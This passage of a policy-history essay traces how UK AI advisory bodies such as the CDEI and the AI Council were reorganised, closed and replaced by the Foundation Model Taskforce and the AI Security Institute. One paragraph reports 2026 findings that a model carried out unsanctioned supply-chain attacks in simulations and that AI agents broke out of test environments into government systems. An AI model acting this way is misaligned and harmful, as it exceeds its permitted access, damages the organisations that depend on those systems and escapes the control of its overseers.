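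Whittingdale said in the UK government's written statement that an internal review and a consultation on the National Data Strategy had persuaded him that organisations needed more active help to use data responsibly. The CDEI's main task would now be to put the government's data and AI policy into practice. He argued that its status as an expert committee was adequate for this, and that Parliament could scrutinise it like any other part of the department.

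A team that carries out ministers' policy does not need legal protection from ministers. But the government had proposed that protection for a body that would give independent advice, and Whittingdale did not explain who would give that advice instead. The new role also made the charities' worry from 2018 more serious, since the CDEI would now help deliver policies that it might otherwise have criticised.

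The change had benefits. According to a later ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament, the CDEI helped the Ministry of Defence write ethical principles for AI and worked on standards for self-driving vehicles. It also ran a prize with the United States for privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people use data while keeping personal details private. Working closely with departments probably made such projects easier. A small statutory adviser with no power to compel anyone might have had its reports ignored.

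A former senior CDEI official gave The Record a less favourable account. The official said staff had at first assumed that the CDEI would get a statutory footing or a place at arm's length from government. By the time it was on its fourth prime minister and seventh secretary of state, ministers "weren't invested in what we were doing". On this account, the CDEI never became independent mainly because ministers neglected it. That seems plausible for the years after 2021, but the September statement was a deliberate choice.

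### The end of the board and the break-up of the unit

Whittingdale had appointed a new advisory board in 2021, with Edwina Dunn as interim chair while the search for a permanent one continued. Two years later the board still had only an interim chair, Neil Lawrence of Cambridge University. In September 2023 the government closed the eight-member board without a public announcement. Officials changed its web page to say so, but in a way that did not trigger an email to subscribers. Lawrence told The Record that there had been "no conversation with me" beforehand, though another member remembered officials giving short notice around August.

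The CDEI thanked its outgoing members in a blog post, *Championing responsible innovation*, on 26 September 2023. One of them, Marion Oswald, argued in her tribute that governments needed "expert, constructive, critical friends" more than ever. She hoped that the CDEI would keep a distinct identity.

The government gave its official explanation in October, in reply to a question from the Bishop of Oxford, Steven Croft, who had sat on the CDEI's original board. Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, said that members had fixed terms ending in September 2023 and that the CDEI would now draw on a broader pool of expertise from across DSIT, according to Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford asks about Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2023). A DSIT spokesperson said that former board members could still contribute.

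These members left because their fixed terms ended, but ministers could have reappointed or replaced them. A pool of experts may well be more flexible and cover more subjects. It is also easier to control, because officials choose whom to consult and when. The board published its minutes, and its members were appointed through the standard public appointments process. One former member thought the members' varied backgrounds helped give the CDEI its independence.

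On 6 February 2024 the CDEI became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (RTA). The unit said the new name better reflected its mission of developing tools for the responsible adoption of AI, in support of DSIT's aim of economic growth (Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, 2024). The new name dropped "ethics" but described fairly accurately what the CDEI had been doing since 2021.

The RTA lasted less than a year. In January 2025, DSIT divided the unit's work among three teams, according to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025). Public sector work, including the ATRS, went to an enlarged Government Digital Service. AI assurance went to the new AI Opportunities Unit, and the survey team joined DSIT's work on digital inclusion. Officials argued that specialists would be more useful working close to the people adopting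 the technology. They also promised a new Responsible AI Advisory Panel at the Government Digital Service.

That October the minister Ian Murray answered a series of parliamentary questions about what had happened. In *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, Murray (2025) wrote that the change of name had not altered the CDEI's remit, although its functions had evolved since 2018. The staff figures show no sign that ministers were shrinking the unit before they broke it up. According to Murray's answer of 29 October, it had the equivalent of 29.9 full-time staff in March 2023 and about 32.9 a year later.

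It is harder to find out how many people still do this work. Murray gave no current staff numbers for it, either in the Government Digital Service or in the rest of DSIT. On 20 October he named the Government Digital Service among the places where the RTA's work now continued. The next day he confirmed that DSIT had disbanded the unit and said there was "no direct equivalence" between its functions and those of the service. He may have meant only that no single team there matched the old unit.

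## How did the bodies treat large models and advanced AI, and what replaced them in 2023?

Most of the three bodies' work concerned AI that did a single job, such as scoring a loan application or choosing a social media post. Meanwhile, a few companies were building large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can write, answer questions and produce computer code. They are the best-known kind of foundation model, which is trained on very broad data and can be adapted by developers to many tasks. The American company OpenAI introduced one of the first famous examples, GPT-3, in 2020. The AI Council sent ministers its main warning about such models in December 2022, six months before ministers closed the council.

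### General intelligence in the national strategy

In its Roadmap of January 2021, the UK AI Council suggested a research programme on methods for "safe, ethical, explainable and reproducible AI". It mostly used "safe" to mean that systems should work securely and reliably in ordinary use. The Council did not discuss large language models or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. It also did not discuss the possibility that people might lose control of an advanced system, although Stuart Russell, one of the experts it consulted, had published a book on that problem in 2019.

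The Council recognised that recent advances had come from increasing data, networks and computing power by factors of a million or more. But it expected some of the next generation of AI to learn from much smaller data sets, and hoped the Alan Turing Institute could help Britain "leap-frog" current methods. This was a reasonable bet for a country that could not match American spending, but over the next few years the most important advances came from larger models.

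Ministers went further than the Council that September. The *National AI Strategy* said the government "takes the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" "seriously", along with the unpredictable changes this would bring to Britain and the world. A non-aligned system is one whose goals conflict with what people want. Ministers accepted that AGI might sound like science fiction, but said that people outside the fringes of the field worried about it too. They were still concerned first with existing systems, and expected AI to transform society long before any system "wakes up".

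The strategy attached three main actions to this position, none of which came with a budget. The Office for AI would coordinate work across government to assess long-term safety and risks, including whether the government had enough technical expertise. Within six months, officials would set up "horizon scanning", a regular watch for new developments that might affect safety. Over a year or more, they would work with defence and security officials and leading researchers on how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks.

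When the UK government reported on its progress in July 2022, it described its work on several other promises from the same chapter, including the assurance roadmap, a hub for technical standards and the algorithmic transparency standard. It did not mention AGI, long-term safety or catastrophic risk, although the horizon scanning should have started by that spring. Officials may have done some of the work in private, especially with the security agencies, but the government had no public results ten months after taking a clear public position on AGI.

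### The memo on language models

The AI Council turned to large language models within weeks of OpenAI releasing ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Its draft memo, *The UK Large Language Models opportunity* (2022), uses GPT-3 as its example and does not mention ChatGPT. The Council told ministers that the technology was improving quickly and could tutor students, summarise patients' records for doctors, and answer people's questions about public services. It also noted that models could reinforce bias, present false information and mislead users who mistook them for people.

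The AI Council's main worry was that Britain had fallen behind the American and Chinese technology firms that led the field, and it thought the gap would grow unless the government acted. Many other AI methods suit small teams spread across the country, but large language models need money, computing power and expertise in one place. British start-ups lacked long-term capital, and academics lacked computing power. The Council did not think freely available open-source models would solve the problem, because it expected them to develop much more slowly than the best commercial systems.

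The memo was most specific about national security. The Council thought hostile states were probably already using language models to spread disinformation, approach British and allied personnel in chat rooms and deliver malicious software. It warned that within two to five years, models might scan computer code for weaknesses and write programs to exploit them in real time, identify undercover agents by analysing material from across the web, or help inflame cultural conflict. Defenders could use the same technology, for example to detect fake content.

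The warning about cyberattacks was a good forecast. In September 2026, less than four years later, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which compromise software or services that other organisations rely on. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) reported that AI agents had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. The Council had considered that people might use models as weapons, but not that models might take harmful actions nobody had asked for.

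Its remedy was a "national and sovereign" capability in language models, though what this meant is not entirely clear. In places the Council called for investment in a British model, but most of its practical proposals were less ambitious. Public bodies would become early customers for existing models, government contracts would help British AI companies grow, and universities and businesses would work together on the next generation of models. Ministers would also discuss regulation with allies. The formal recommendation was only to examine the options, set out the risks of doing nothing and make a plan.

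The Council wanted some of the public work to involve specialist companies that were "British founded, headquartered and owned". Faculty, the consultancy run by Council member Marc Warner, was the kind of company that might have benefited. That was a good reason to get a second opinion on how to spend the money. It doesn't make the advice wrong, though, and ministers had appointed people from industry for their knowledge of the market.

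A British model would have reduced the country's dependence on foreign suppliers and given its security agencies a system they could control, but it would not have stopped hostile states from using their own models. The Council later cited estimates that GPT-3 had cost $5 million to $12 million to train. The government could easily have afforded that once, but the model would have needed constant investment to stay useful. Keeping up with the largest technology companies would have been much harder, and the memo gave no estimate of the cost.

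### A proving ground for AI

Five members followed up the memo with a longer briefing in April 2023, the AI Council's *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023). Neil Lawrence led the group, which also included Tabitha Goldstaub, Wendy Hall, Nick Jennings and Marc Warner. The government had announced a taskforce on foundation models in March, and they offered their work as a way to refine its scope. They no longer used the word "sovereign". Instead, they argued that Britain needed a national capability with seven functions:

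- **Scrutinise:** test what foundation models can do and where they fail.
- **Steward:** create standards for responsible development and make sure developers apply them.
- **Grow:** build up British companies through government contracts and partnerships with business.
- **Promote:** encourage safe use where society needs it, with public bodies as early customers.
- **Innovate:** provide the infrastructure for open research.
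- **Collaborate:** work with other countries and raise Britain's profile in the field.
- **Secure:** make sure the country has the AI it needs for national security and can respond to new threats.

The list covered nearly everything a government might want to do about foundation models, but the members did not rank the functions, some of which could easily conflict. For example, an organisation responsible for promoting a technology may be reluctant to publish bad test results, and open research can make dangerous capabilities easier to copy. In the briefing, the members also said little about advanced AI beyond the models of the day. They warned of possible "rapid discontinuities" in what AI could do, but did not discuss AGI or loss of control.

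An annex to the briefing contained a more specific idea, an "AI proving ground" modelled on the US National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA). The American government set up NACA in 1915 because it feared that European countries at war were overtaking it in aircraft design. By the start of the Second World War, NACA had a proving ground at Langley Field in Virginia, where engineers and pilots tested each new aircraft in wind tunnels and test flights before deployment. They also worked with manufacturers on problems that pilots found in use. NACA set the first national standards for how aircraft should handle, and later became part of the space agency NASA.

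The AI Council drew three lessons from this history. NACA was nationally prominent, it tested aircraft without building them, and its researchers worked closely with the people who flew them. At a British proving ground for foundation models, leading scientists would likewise test systems that private companies had built, then work with engineers in industry and government to fix problems that arose in use. This was quite different from the memo's proposal to invest in a British model, and probably much cheaper, though the Council gave no budget for it.

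The comparison with aircraft has limits. Engineers can agree on many of the things a safe aircraft must do, but a foundation model has thousands of possible uses and no obvious standard for passing. The American government was also a major buyer of military aircraft, so manufacturers had a strong reason to cooperate with its testers. Britain would be testing models from foreign companies with many other customers. The Council did not explain why those companies would submit their models, or what would happen if a model failed.

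### How the AI Security Institute compares

AISI, which grew out of the government's taskforce, does much of the testing that the Council had in mind. It examines companies' models, often before their release, and says it has now tested more than 30 of the most advanced ones. It also reports having more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. Like NACA, which improved its own wind tunnels, AISI develops its own testing tools. One of them, Inspect, is free to use, and several other countries' safety institutes have adopted it.

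AISI has a narrower purpose than the proposed proving ground. Its testing focuses on serious dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, and on how well companies' safeguards work. The Council had also wanted testers to help businesses and public services use AI successfully. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, argue that AISI should now take on some of this wider work by supporting British assurance firms and helping public bodies decide what checks to require. They acknowledge that ministers would first have to widen its remit.

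AISI cannot compel companies to share their models, a weakness that the Council's plan also left unresolved. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. British testers got access back after 17 days. Two months later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of legal powers over access among ten critical gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. It pointed out that AISI is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release.

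These similarities do not mean that the Council's proposal led to AISI. The government announced its taskforce before the members wrote their briefing, and a proving ground does not appear in the minutes of the Council's last two meetings. The members may have influenced officials in conversation, but it is just as possible that both groups reached the idea independently.

### The changes of 2023

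Prime Minister Rishi Sunak created DSIT in February 2023. Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, writes that the new department had a clear logic because it brought related policies together and signalled that they were a priority. Its creation meant that BEIS and DCMS no longer shared the Office for AI, so there was less need for a separate unit to coordinate two ministries.

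The March Budget included £900 million for computing power, and in April ministers gave the Foundation Model Taskforce an initial £100 million. DSIT's head of digital regulation also ran the Taskforce at first, and briefed the UK AI Council about it on 26 April. Council members supported the plan and said they would like to stay involved. On 18 June the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and entrepreneur, to chair the Taskforce.

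The AI Council met for the last time three days later. Sixteen members attended the 90-minute meeting, according to the UK AI Council, and Goldstaub told them they would not meet again as a group. Chloe Smith, then the Secretary of State, thanked them and said their terms were coming to an end. A senior official explained that DSIT wanted a more flexible way to get advice, on other technologies as well as AI, and would invite experts, including Council members, to advise on particular issues as needed. Members asked that the new arrangement include a diversity of views, look ahead to new developments and provide "critical challenge".

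Members then discussed the two subjects on which the government might have most needed outside advice: whether regulators could carry out the white paper's plans, and the risks to democracy and from the government's own use of AI. They said they were more confident in some regulators than in others.

Officials then asked where Britain should focus its AI safety research. Members recommended interdisciplinary work, better public understanding, and frameworks for weighing risks and opportunities. They also thought the country should try to influence AI systems before companies released them. The Taskforce's successor would later do something close to this. The minutes do not mention Hogarth or the Taskforce.

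The explanation about members' terms was accurate but incomplete. Under the Council's rules, members appointed in May 2019 could have stayed until 2025. The more important reason was that DSIT no longer wanted a standing committee.

The Taskforce was also much better suited to practical work because it could hire researchers and examine models directly, whereas Council members were part-time volunteers. But the Council had met regularly, published minutes and advised on subjects ranging from schools to data protection. Advisers whom officials consult individually have less chance to agree on a criticism and make it public.

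### Present harms and future risks

A dispute about the government's priorities intensified when the CDEI's board closed in September. Lawrence and an unnamed fellow board member defended work on AI tools already in use. Wendy Hall, whose 2017 review had led to the AI Council, told the House of Lords that she could not say whether Britain had a functioning AI strategy. Someone with her experience should have been able to, because ministers had promised in 2022 to update their action plan every year.

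Ministers defended both closures by citing expired terms and a wider pool of advisers. Hogarth argued that the most capable AI systems needed urgent attention. If capabilities were growing quickly, the government had little time to hire people who could understand them, and waiting for clear evidence of harm might mean acting too late.

The case for the older work was that there was already evidence of automated systems affecting people's jobs, benefits and access to credit, and that the government could act on the tools it used itself. What it learned about accountability and testing from these systems might also help with more powerful ones. A public body that cannot explain how it selects benefit claims for checking is unlikely to manage a more capable system well.

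Some supporters of this work also thought large models were important. Lawrence and Hall had both worked on the April briefing, which asked the government to test such models. The older work could continue alongside the new Taskforce, since the CDEI kept its staff through the change. The main disagreement was whether ministers still needed independent committees that looked at AI as a whole. AISI has an advisory board, which includes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, but the institute's remit excludes most of the subjects that the AI Council and the CDEI's board covered.

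Later events have supported Hogarth's sense of urgency. The attacks and escapes reported in 2026 would have been much harder to understand if the government had only started recruiting testers that year. But these events do not show that the government had to close the other bodies to make room for the Taskforce. The AI Council's members were unpaid, and their views on regulators' readiness would have been useful later.

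On 6 February 2024, the day the CDEI changed its name, Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State, told Parliament that the government would no longer use the Office for AI as a separate brand. According to UKAuthority, she said this was because AI had become central to DSIT's wider work. She said the department was strengthening its AI teams in a new AI Policy Directorate and in the AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called. The government's *Office for Artificial Intelligence* page confirms that the Office became part of the directorate.

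DSIT lasted until July 2026, when the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, divided its work among other departments. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, responsibility for AI strategy and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, and a new AI Taskforce was to lead the overall strategy.
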